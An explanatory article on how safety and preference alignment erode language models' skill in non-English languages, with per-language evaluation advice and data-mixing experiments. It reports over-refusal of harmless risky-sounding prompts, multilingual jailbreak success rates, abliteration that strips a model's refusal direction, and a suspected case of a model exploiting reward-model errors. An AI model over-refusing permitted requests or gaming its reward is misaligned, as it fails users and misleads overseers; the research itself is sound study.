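# Preserving multilingual skill during alignment through data balancing and model merging

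## How alignment weakens a model in languages other than English

Alignment is the training after pretraining that teaches a language model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and avoid harm. It can also weaken abilities the model already had, often more in some languages than in others. A model may become safer in English but noticeably worse at answering questions in Japanese or Arabic. Multilingual retention is how much of its earlier skill in each language a model keeps after alignment.

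In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it on MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects in 15 languages. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, average accuracy fell from 58.26% to 50.55%. Accuracy in English fell only from 73.71% to 71.60%, while accuracy in Japanese fell from 62.56% to 35.59%. After direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the average was still 58.04%.

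### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The model gets most of its grammar and factual knowledge from this stage. English usually dominates the text, so the model's skill already differs between languages before alignment begins. Researchers call a language high-resource when plenty of text and labelled examples exist for it, and low-resource when few do. Qin and colleagues put English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese in the high group, Arabic, Korean and Thai in a middle group, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in the low group. Bengali is in the low group despite having well over 200 million speakers, because the label depends on how much text is available rather than how many people speak the language.

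A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it prompts with example answers and adjusts the weights so that each token of the answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to it.

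Preference training works from comparisons between answers. Some developers first fit a separate reward model that scores answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and learns from stored pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

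Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the frozen copy. The model can lower the loss without learning the chosen answer word for word.

Safety training usually applies these same techniques to harmful requests paired with refusals or safe redirections. Good training data of any kind is hard to find outside English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with a "multilingual" SFT mix, assembled by a team at the company Cohere, that was still 90% English.

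### What the SFT and DPO runs had in common

Qin and colleagues' SFT and DPO runs used the same dataset, with queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For each query, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer and a harmful one in the query's language. DPO used both answers, while SFT used only the safe one. Both runs updated all the model's weights. The table gives MMMLU accuracy for two of the four models tested. Of the languages in the table, only Japanese was absent from the training data.

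| Model and training | 15-language average | English | Chinese | Arabic | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 58.26 | 73.71 | 67.34 | 52.65 | 46.24 | 62.56 |
| after SFT | 50.55 | 71.60 | 60.05 | 36.80 | 42.57 | 35.59 |
| after DPO | 58.04 | 73.29 | 66.91 | 52.64 | 46.10 | 62.05 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, before | 48.17 | 62.46 | 51.23 | 44.85 | 38.54 | 47.49 |
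| after SFT | 17.65 | 28.28 | 21.93 | 14.34 | 25.35 | 12.43 |
| after DPO | 41.53 | 61.56 | 47.36 | 38.21 | 30.66 | 41.85 |

Qwen2.5 lost almost 16 points in Arabic although it had trained on Arabic, so including a language in training does not by itself protect it. The damage did not bring extra safety either. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully) fell from 20.26% to 15.59% with SFT and to 14.13% with DPO. Qin and colleagues also count unusable replies as successful attacks.

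The experiment does not isolate the training objective, so it cannot show that SFT causes forgetting or that DPO prevents it. The team searched learning rates (the size of each training step) from 5e-7 to 2e-5, a fortyfold range, and did not report which value each run used, so a larger step for SFT could explain part of the gap. DPO also lowered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's scores by 6.6 points on average, with Swahili falling from 36.43% to 17.38%.

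In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found a similar contrast under different conditions. They tuned two multilingual models on seven European languages. SFT on translated answers in all seven lowered the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya by 3.8 to 11.3 points in every language, including English. DPO on pairs of the models' own answers never lowered either model's scores by more than 1.3 points. But the SFT runs used a learning rate forty times higher than the DPO runs, and data from a different source.

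A third setup in the same paper kept the SFT objective and the high learning rate but trained each model on its own best-scoring answers. The larger model, EuroLLM-9B, ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 5.0 when it trained on all the languages together, so training on answers it had not written itself probably caused much of the harm in its case. Tiny Aya still lost between 4.5 and 10.5 points. Zhang and colleagues credit the DPO objective, arguing that a loss that depends only on the ordering of two answers tolerates translation errors that SFT would copy. That is plausible, but a run with matched learning rates would be better evidence.

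### Catastrophic forgetting

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting: new training overwrites abilities that the new data do not exercise. A language model keeps no separate compartment for Thai. Many of the same weights serve Thai, English and arithmetic at once, and each training step moves them in whatever direction reduces the error on the current batch of examples. If the batch is English, nothing in the calculation registers what happens to Thai. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the Thai loss changes by roughly

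$$\Delta L_{\text{Thai}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{Thai}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{batch}}$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the English and Thai gradients point in broadly similar directions, training on English also improves Thai, and it can help other languages in the same way. If they point in broadly opposite directions, training on English makes Thai worse, and a larger learning rate increases the damage.

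The effect is easiest to see when a multilingual model is fine-tuned on only one language. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) trained the multilingual model mT5 to summarise how-to guides in English, then gave it guides in other languages. When training updated all the weights, the smallest version summarised Russian guides in Russian 0.0% of the time, and the largest did so 57.5% of the time. The largest model's figure rose to 84.4% when the team froze its weights and trained only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input. When all the weights were trained, more than 60% of the largest model's output for Russian and Thai guides was already plain Latin-alphabet characters at the first saved checkpoint, 5,000 steps into a run of 100,000.

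A model can lose skill in any language that fine-tuning leaves out, whether or not the training focuses on English. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), fine-tuning on translation for African languages worsened an automatic quality score by 95.1% for Asian languages and 81.0% for European ones. Adding text pairs in the Asian and European languages cut the losses to 16.8% and 6.7%, and the African languages gained about as much as before. The ability to produce a language seems especially easy to lose. The small translation models in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) lost more than ten points of quality when translating into languages left out of fine-tuning, even with techniques that make the internal representations of different languages more similar.

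### Four symptoms

The most obvious sign is that the model gives wrong answers on tasks it used to solve, as in the MMMLU scores. But a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge. After SFT, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 5.00% in French, while guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to name a valid option.

Another symptom is replying in the wrong language, which Marchisio and colleagues call language confusion. They distinguish replies entirely in the wrong language from those with stray lines or words. Their main measure is the share of replies in which every line is in the language the user wanted. Across six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the pretrained Llama 2 70B scored 98.5%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 6.0%. To test the cause, they fine-tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R. On a wider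 set of languages, English-only SFT lowered its score from 86.2% to 77.8%, and English-only preference training lowered it to 74.3%. SFT on data that was one-tenth multilingual raised it to 98.3%.

Models can also wrongly switch to a language other than English. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, after English-only training meant to remove particular knowledge. Leading models now make such errors far less often than Llama 2 did. On a test in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports stray Latin letters in 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's replies, 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's. Automatic checkers can count a language error as a wrong answer. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that solve a German puzzle correctly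 but are marked wrong for answering "green" instead of "grün".

Answers can also become less detailed or more stiffly written while staying correct and in the right language. Multiple-choice tests don't measure this. Length is a poor substitute, since Vu and colleagues found that their frozen model's shorter Vietnamese summaries were often as good as the reference texts or better. The usual measure is a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's on the same prompt. It depends heavily on the judge. With one judge model, Zhang and colleagues' DPO-tuned Tiny Aya beat its starting point in all seven languages, but with another it narrowly failed to do so in Danish and English. They did not test their SFT models this way, so it is unknown whether the lost points came with less detailed or stiffer answers.

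Finally, a model may comply with a harmful request in one language that it would refuse in another, or it may refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. Before any extra training, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.54% in English on MultiJail and 69.52% in Swahili. Safety training can widen such a gap. SFT lowered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's rate from 0.95% to 0.00% in English but raised it from 51.43% to 95.87% in Thai. These rates can include gibberish as well as harmful help, because unusable replies count as successful attacks. Qin and colleagues say that harmful replies dominate except in the Qwen models' Swahili, but they don't report the split for the LLaMA-2 run. They do report it for Qwen3-8B in Swahili, where 57.14% of replies were unusable and 6.67% unsafe after they applied their own method. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests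 in each language, because harmful prompts can't reveal it.

### Why an English score hides the damage

Testing only in English can miss large losses in other languages. After SFT, Qwen2.5 lost 2.1 points in English on MMMLU, which a developer might well have accepted in exchange for safety. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, its English score rose from 90.0% to 91.2% while its Thai score fell from 76.8% to 25.2%. Qwen3-8B after SFT gained 1.4 points in English on MMMLU and lost 13.4 in Bengali.

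Losses in other languages sometimes come with a drop in English, which makes them easier to notice. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half its English score after SFT, and Tiny Aya lost 7.9 points in English. Milder losses are more dangerous because English can hold up, and the model may be released without anyone noticing them. An average over languages is only slightly safer to rely on, because a large gain in one language can hide a loss in another. Qwen3-8B's MGSM average rose from 64.87% to 73.42% after SFT, largely because English rose from 51.6% to 92.8%, while Swahili fell by 8 points.

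A developer can apply remedies before, during and after training. The first step is to measure skill and safety separately in each language, both before and after training. The developer then chooses the language share (the fraction of the data in each language) and the safety share (the fraction that teaches safe behaviour). Where good answers in a language are scarce, the developer can use English as a pivot by translating English answers, having the model learn from its own answers to questions it has also seen in English, as Qin and colleagues do, or training it to reason in English and reply in the user's language. During training, the developer can mix pretraining text back in, which is called replay. Vu and colleagues reduced the drift into English with a mix containing only 1% unlabelled multilingual text. After training, the developer can merge the weights of several checkpoints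 (saved copies of a model), such as a safety-tuned one with a general one, or an aligned model with others tuned on single languages. A developer can also limit what training overwrites by changing only selected weights, or by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. This can reduce performance on the task itself. Vu and colleagues' models whose main weights stayed fixed kept to the target language better than the fully trained ones but wrote worse English summaries.

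## Measuring skill and safety separately in each language

A before-and-after comparison in each language uses the same prompts and settings for the checkpoint from before alignment and the finished model. The tests are best chosen before training, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can usually find one on which the model did well.

Each language needs at least six scores, since the symptoms of damage can appear separately:

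| What to measure | Suitable test | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice exam, such as MMMLU | Lower accuracy |
| Reasoning | Maths problems, such as MGSM | Lower accuracy |
| Open-ended answers | Same prompts to both checkpoints, with a judge comparing the answers | Win rate below 50% against the starting checkpoint |
| Reply language | Open questions and a language-identification program | Fewer replies wholly in the user's language |
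| Safety | Harmful requests, such as MultiJail | Higher attack success rate |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as XSTest | More refusals |

Skill tests work best when they use the same questions in every language. Otherwise, a low Thai score may only mean that the Thai questions were harder. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used P-MMEval, a parallel suite that includes versions of MMMLU and MGSM as well as tests of logic, common sense and instruction-following.

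A raw pretrained model is an awkward baseline for open-ended tests. Marchisio and colleagues found that the base version of Command R often translated a non-English instruction instead of carrying it out. When they put five worked examples before each prompt, the share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 86.2% to 99.0%. Without the examples, a developer might credit alignment with a gain that better prompting alone can achieve.

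Other generation settings also affect the results. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's replies, and that this rate varied by 6.8 points across language versions of the prompts. They raised the limit to 4,096. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When Marchisio and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the share of Command R's Japanese replies without stray English words fell from 96.9% to 74.5%.

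### Testing the language of the reply

Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt. In another 4,500, the user asks in English for an answer in a different language. The team removed questions with one-word answers and requests for lists or code, because language-identification programs are unreliable on short or unusual text.

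A program called fastText identifies the language of each line longer than four words, and a second check looks for stray words. If $R$ is the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the replies with at least one stray word, the two pass rates are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

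The word-level rate (WPR) covers only replies that passed the line-level test (LPR), so it means little on its own. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its line-level rate is 1% but its word-level rate is 100%.

Training can also move the two rates in opposite directions. Multilingual preference training raised the Command R base model's line-level rate from 86.2% to 98.9%, while its word-level rate fell from 98.7% to 93.4%. In languages written in the Latin alphabet, the word-level check detects only characters from other scripts, so an English word in a German answer passes.

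Good models now score close to the maximum when the prompt and the answer are in the same language. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 99.0%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar near-perfect result for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose predecessor often switched to English. For such models, this half of the benchmark is mainly useful for detecting damage, which any clear drop after alignment would indicate. English prompts that ask for an answer in another language leave more room for scores to differ. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the simplest of these and 82.1% of the most complex.

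### Averages and margins of error

An average across languages can be a poor guide to how a model performs in each one. Llama 3 70B Instruct had an average line-level pass rate of 46.0%, but it scored 100% in English, 98.3% in Spanish and 0.0% in Korean. Models with similar averages can also be weak in different languages. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 73.0% and Mistral Large 69.9%, but Mixtral scored much higher in Hindi (71.0% to 19.0%) and much lower in Italian (72.0% to 99.0%).

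Scores for single languages are noisier than averages, because each rests on fewer prompts. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model wins 75% of its comparisons on 200 prompts in one language, the size of the Dolly-200 set that some researchers use to compare merged models. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%. Reducing the margin to 3 points in that language would take 800 prompts. Pooling six languages gives 1,200 comparisons and a margin of about 2.5 points if the comparisons are independent. But a translated prompt that is hard in one language is often hard in the others, and a correlation of 0.2 between languages raises the pooled margin to about 3.5 points.

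Comparing the two checkpoints question by question makes better use of a small test. Suppose that out of 200 Thai questions, the model answered 12 correctly only before training and 4 correctly only after. Accuracy fell by 4 points, and because only those 16 questions changed, the margin of error on that drop is about 3.9 points. Treating the two scores as though they came from different questions would widen the margin to around 8.5 points, and the loss would look like noise.

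Safety is even harder to measure because the failure rates are low. On MultiJail's 315 prompts, an attack success rate of 5% has a margin of error of 2.4 points. A model with no failures on these prompts could still have a true attack success rate of about 1%.

Testing many languages also produces false positives. With 15 independent tests at the 95% level, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is slightly above 50%. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this when they compared translating only the instruction in a harmful request with translating only its harmful content. On 190 requests, differences of about 5.3 points in the refusal rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek were not significant after the correction, but a 13.7-point difference for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish was. Tests that translate the whole prompt would miss that difference, although bilingual people often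 mix languages.

### Errors in translated tests

Most non-English tests are translated from English, and translation can make a question easier or harder. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents errors in Global-MMLU and Okapi, two translated versions of MMLU, the English exam behind MMMLU. When a translator handles a question and its answer options separately, the grammatical gender of the words can give away the correct option. Human translations can contain errors too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a human-translated MGSM problem in which "Tuesday" became "Thursday", which made the expected answer wrong. Translation errors accounted for a significant portion of the wrong answers examined in the paper. Faults in the program that extracts the final number from each reply also distorted the results.

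These errors distort comparisons between languages more than comparisons between two checkpoints in the same language. If a Thai question is impossible to answer, both checkpoints will usually get it wrong, and the difference between their scores stays about the same. A question that reveals its own answer is more of a problem, because a model that has lost the relevant knowledge can still get it right. Answer-extraction errors can also differ between checkpoints, because alignment often changes how a model formats its answers. A developer should therefore read a sample of the failed replies in each language before concluding from a lower score that the model has lost skill.

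*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of multilingual safety and found that many relied on machine translation alone. Of the datasets it classified, 89.7% included at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, and only 7.7% included one from the least-resourced. A developer working on a low-resource language may need to commission a safety test from native speakers.

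### Model judges outside English

Scoring open-ended answers and safety usually requires a judge, and most developers use another language model. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models on 25 languages to see whether their verdicts stayed the same from one language to another. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa. A kappa score compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

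$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, and scores were lowest in low-resource languages. Larger judges and judges trained on multilingual data were not consistently better, but combining several judges helped.

Few researchers check LLM judges in low-resource languages, where the risk of error is greatest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource evaluation. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those judged answers in low-resource languages. The survey also cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores than people do, especially in low-resource languages and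 those with non-Latin scripts. A judge that scores Bengali answers too generously could miss a real decline in that language.

The developer should therefore use the same judge and instructions for every checkpoint and have native speakers check a sample of verdicts in each language. Changing the instructions may change the verdicts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages and reports that the effects vary with the judge. Scoring refusals and harmful answers separately also helps. Zhou and colleagues compared two automatic judges with human labels on 185 replies, and both judges agreed with people more often about whether a model had refused than about whether its answer was unsafe.

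### Safety Cost

A model can answer a harmless question but leave out useful detail because the topic sounds dangerous, and refusal rates don't capture this. Yoon and colleagues devised a measure, Safety Cost, to capture both these omissions and outright refusals. They compare a safety-trained model with an "unaligned" counterpart that still follows instructions but rarely refuses.

They made no twins by retraining for their main experiment. Instead they used copies of released models altered by a technique called abliteration. It finds a direction $r$ in the model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then removes that direction from the weights that write to it:

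$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

where $r$ has length 1. The cost in language $L$ is the probability that a judge finds the twin's answer more helpful, and the marginal cost is the difference from English:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L), \qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

Yoon and colleagues used harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). They took 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests, XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and was told not to reward refusals. The team measured unsafe replies separately, on MultiJail.

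| Model | Cost in English | Mean cost in five other languages | Difference | Unsafe replies in English | Range in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | 7.9% | 8.9–16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | 6.7% | 3.2–9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | 5.4% | 3.5–8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | 6.7% | 3.5–10.2% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that "non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost than English users", but this was true of only two of their four models. Llama-3.3 showed almost no average difference, and Qwen3 showed the reverse.

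The evidence for Gemma is good. On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused 22% of the harmless prompts in English, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese, while the other version refused none. Refusals explained less of the drop in performance on the other two tests. When both versions answered, the judge usually cited how practical or complete the answers were.

Several checks support the judge's verdicts. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, found similar gaps between languages, and translating the answers back into English before judging changed little. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, also rated almost 100 pairs each. Their kappa scores for agreement with the judge were 0.657, 0.627 and 0.646 respectively. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody checked the verdicts in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

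The team also tested whether removing the refusal direction had harmed some languages more than others. On 300 ordinary prompts that did not sound risky, Gemma's average gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to −0.1. Most of the gap therefore depends on prompts that sound risky. Answer length also accounts for some of it, since among pairs of similar length the gap was 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

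The paper also claims that most languages face a "double penalty" of higher cost and weaker protection. This is less convincing, because Yoon and colleagues measure protection by how far the rate of unsafe replies falls from the twin to the released model. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 60.0% to 3.2% in Thai and from 66.0% to 6.7% in English. The drop was slightly larger in English, so Thai has weaker protection by their measure, even though the released model gave fewer unsafe replies in Thai. Developers would learn more from the final attack success rate.

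### Ties and the meaning of a low cost

Yoon and colleagues don't say how they score ties, but they treat the aligned model's win rate as one minus the cost, which works only if a tie counts as half a win for each side. Two identical models would therefore have a cost of 50, and a lower figure means that the judge preferred the safety-trained model overall. Gemma's mean cost outside English is 36.8, so its safety-trained version still did better than its counterpart in those languages on average, though by a smaller margin than in English.

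Part of Gemma's English advantage may come from how the twin was made. The twin's English answers were typically about 0.71 times as long as the released model's, while answer lengths in the other languages were nearly equal. The alteration also lowered the twin's average P-MMEval score to 62.2, from the released model's 66.0. A developer who has the real checkpoint from before safety training can avoid this problem by using it as the twin.

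Ties also pull the twin's win rate towards 50%, because each tie counts as half a win. Suppose the twin wins three times as often as it loses in two languages. If 20% of comparisons are ties in one language and 80% are ties in the other, its win rates are 70% and 55%. Tie rates probably vary between languages. In the human check, the annotator or the judge called a tie in 41 of 98 English pairs but only 24 of 98 Korean pairs. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would make the results easier to interpret.

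Yoon and colleagues ran one experiment without abliteration, and its result goes against their main finding. They trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, divided equally among the six languages. One model also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions in those languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. On the over-refusal tests XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, the safety examples raised over-refusal by 57.9 points in English, compared with a mean of 41.6 in the other languages tested (41.5 in Chinese, 43.8 in Vietnamese, 41.4 in Arabic and 39.5 in Thai). The team left out Korean because the small models often produced broken text in it.

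They attribute the result to safety training that barely took effect outside English. If a model has learned caution only in English, it will still answer harmless Thai questions, so safety training makes it only slightly less useful to Thai users. But it may also answer harmful ones. A small loss of usefulness can therefore mean that protection in a language is either well judged or missing, and we can distinguish the two only by measuring the attack success rate in that language.

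The explanation is plausible, but Yoon and colleagues report neither refusals nor unsafe replies for this pair of models. Missing protection can't explain the whole result either. If the safety examples had done nothing in Thai, the score should have been near 50, but the safety-trained model clearly won. The two sets of 20,000 examples differed in language and source as well as purpose, so the safety examples may have taught the model to write fuller answers in every language.

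Yoon and colleagues give the same explanation for why the released Qwen3-32B loses less skill outside English. The model's rates of unsafe replies do little to support it. The rate was 6.7% in both English and Thai and 3.5% in Chinese, and only Korean, at 10.2%, was noticeably worse than English.

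## Dividing instruction and preference data among languages

After measuring how well a model does in each language, a developer decides how much of the training data each language should get. Most instruction data are in English, so using all of it in its original proportions leaves the weaker languages with a tiny share. Raising that share means repeating their few examples many times and training for fewer steps on English.

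### Proportional, equal and tempered sampling

During training, a program repeatedly picks a language and then an example in that language. If language $l$ has $n_l$ items, one formula covers the usual ways of picking:

$$p_l = \frac{n_l^{a}}{\sum_k n_k^{a}}$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability that the next example is in language $l$. Setting $a = 1$ samples languages in proportion to their share of the data (proportional sampling), while $a = 0$ samples them all equally. Values in between give tempered sampling, which raises the share of small languages without making all the shares equal. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.3 in pretraining and traces the method to XLM and XLM-R, two earlier multilingual models.

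Suppose a developer has 80,000 English items, 15,000 Spanish and 5,000 Swahili. With $a = 0.5$, the square roots of these counts are about 283, 122 and 71. They add up to 476, so English gets 283/476, or 59%, of the draws. In $N$ draws, each item in language $l$ comes up $N p_l / n_l$ times on average. The table gives the results for 100,000 draws.

| $a$ | English | Spanish | Swahili | Uses of each Swahili item | Uses of each English item |
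|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 15% | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 30% | 21% | 4.3 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7 | 0.42 |

Equal sampling uses each Swahili item nearly seven times and leaves at least 58% of the English items unused. If training ran for 300,000 draws, it would use each Swahili item 20 times, and the model might memorise the answers rather than learn from them.

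Counting items is only an approximation, because the SFT loss sums over tokens, which gives longer answers more weight. When Zhang and colleagues translated the same examples into six languages, the French, Italian and Spanish versions had more tokens than the Danish, Dutch and German ones. A developer can avoid this by counting tokens in $n_l$ instead, as *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* does.

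The exponent makes no difference when every language has the same number of items. Researchers who study alignment data often make the counts equal by translating one English set. For *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, GPT-5 translated 3,000 preference pairs into each of five languages. Such experiments can show how many languages and examples a model needs, but not which exponent suits uneven data. A value around 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for alignment, though it is a guess based on pretraining.

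### Preference data in 1, 5 and 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed early study of language coverage in preference training, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had been through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but not preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, into the other 22 languages.

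The team generated two answers to each prompt. Cohere's Command model wrote one in English, which the team machine-translated into the target language, and the more multilingual Command R+ wrote the other directly in that language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the data also taught the model being trained to avoid text that sounds translated.

The team compared four mixes:

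- 50,000 prompts in English only
- 50,000 prompts in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese (10,000 each)
- 50,000 prompts in all 23 languages (about 2,200 each)
- 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages (10,000 each)

They trained on each mix with DPO and with an online method called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). In RLOO, the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. With two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, as in this study, the weights move in the direction

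$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores.

GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 open-ended prompts per language. It could call a tie, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still be better than the original. The net score in the table is wins minus losses.

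| Method | Training mix | English: win / loss | 23-language average: win / loss | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English, 50,000 | 52.0 / 33.5 | 43.3 / 40.6 | +2.7 |
| DPO | 5 languages, 50,000 | 50.5 / 28.5 | 43.8 / 39.1 | +4.7 |
| DPO | 23 languages, 50,000 | 44.5 / 36.5 | 47.0 / 37.1 | +9.9 |
| DPO | 23 languages, 230,000 | 57.5 / 31.0 | 50.2 / 39.0 | +11.2 |
| RLOO | English, 50,000 | 47.5 / 38.5 | 46.4 / 38.9 | +7.5 |
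| RLOO | 5 languages, 50,000 | 55.5 / 30.5 | 54.4 / 35.8 | +18.6 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 50,000 | 53.0 / 37.0 | 54.0 / 38.0 | +16.0 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 230,000 | 53.0 / 35.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 | +16.4 |

### More languages or more data

The three mixes of 50,000 prompts show the effect of adding languages without adding data. DPO's net score rose from 2.7 with English alone to 9.9 with 23 languages. RLOO's rose from 7.5 to 18.6 with five languages, then fell to 16.0 with 23. Each score is an average over 4,600 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least 2.6 points. RLOO's gain from the first four extra languages is probably real, but the later drop could be noise. The best number of languages also depended on the task. In a summarisation test covering 15 languages, RLOO's net score was 34.9 after training on five languages and 45.4 after training on 23.

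Adding data without adding languages had a smaller effect. Increasing the prompts in 23 languages from 50,000 to 230,000 raised DPO's win rate by 3.2 points and its loss rate by 1.9, for a net gain of 1.3. The extra data helped DPO more on summaries, where its net score rose from 12.1 to 19.2.

For RLOO, the larger set made almost no difference, but this was a weak test. The model got worse after half a pass through the 230,000 prompts, so the team reported its earlier peak performance. Half a pass is 115,000 prompts, only slightly more than the 100,000 in two passes through the smaller set. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which may be more common in some languages than in others.

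They also conclude that DPO is prone to interference between languages, because its English win rate fell as they added languages while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. But the shortage of English examples, rather than the presence of other languages, may have caused the drop. The fourth mix had all 23 languages but 10,000 English prompts instead of 2,200, and DPO's net score in English was 26.5, higher than the 18.5 after English-only training. This is uncertain, since with 200 test prompts the margin of error on each English net score is about 12 points.

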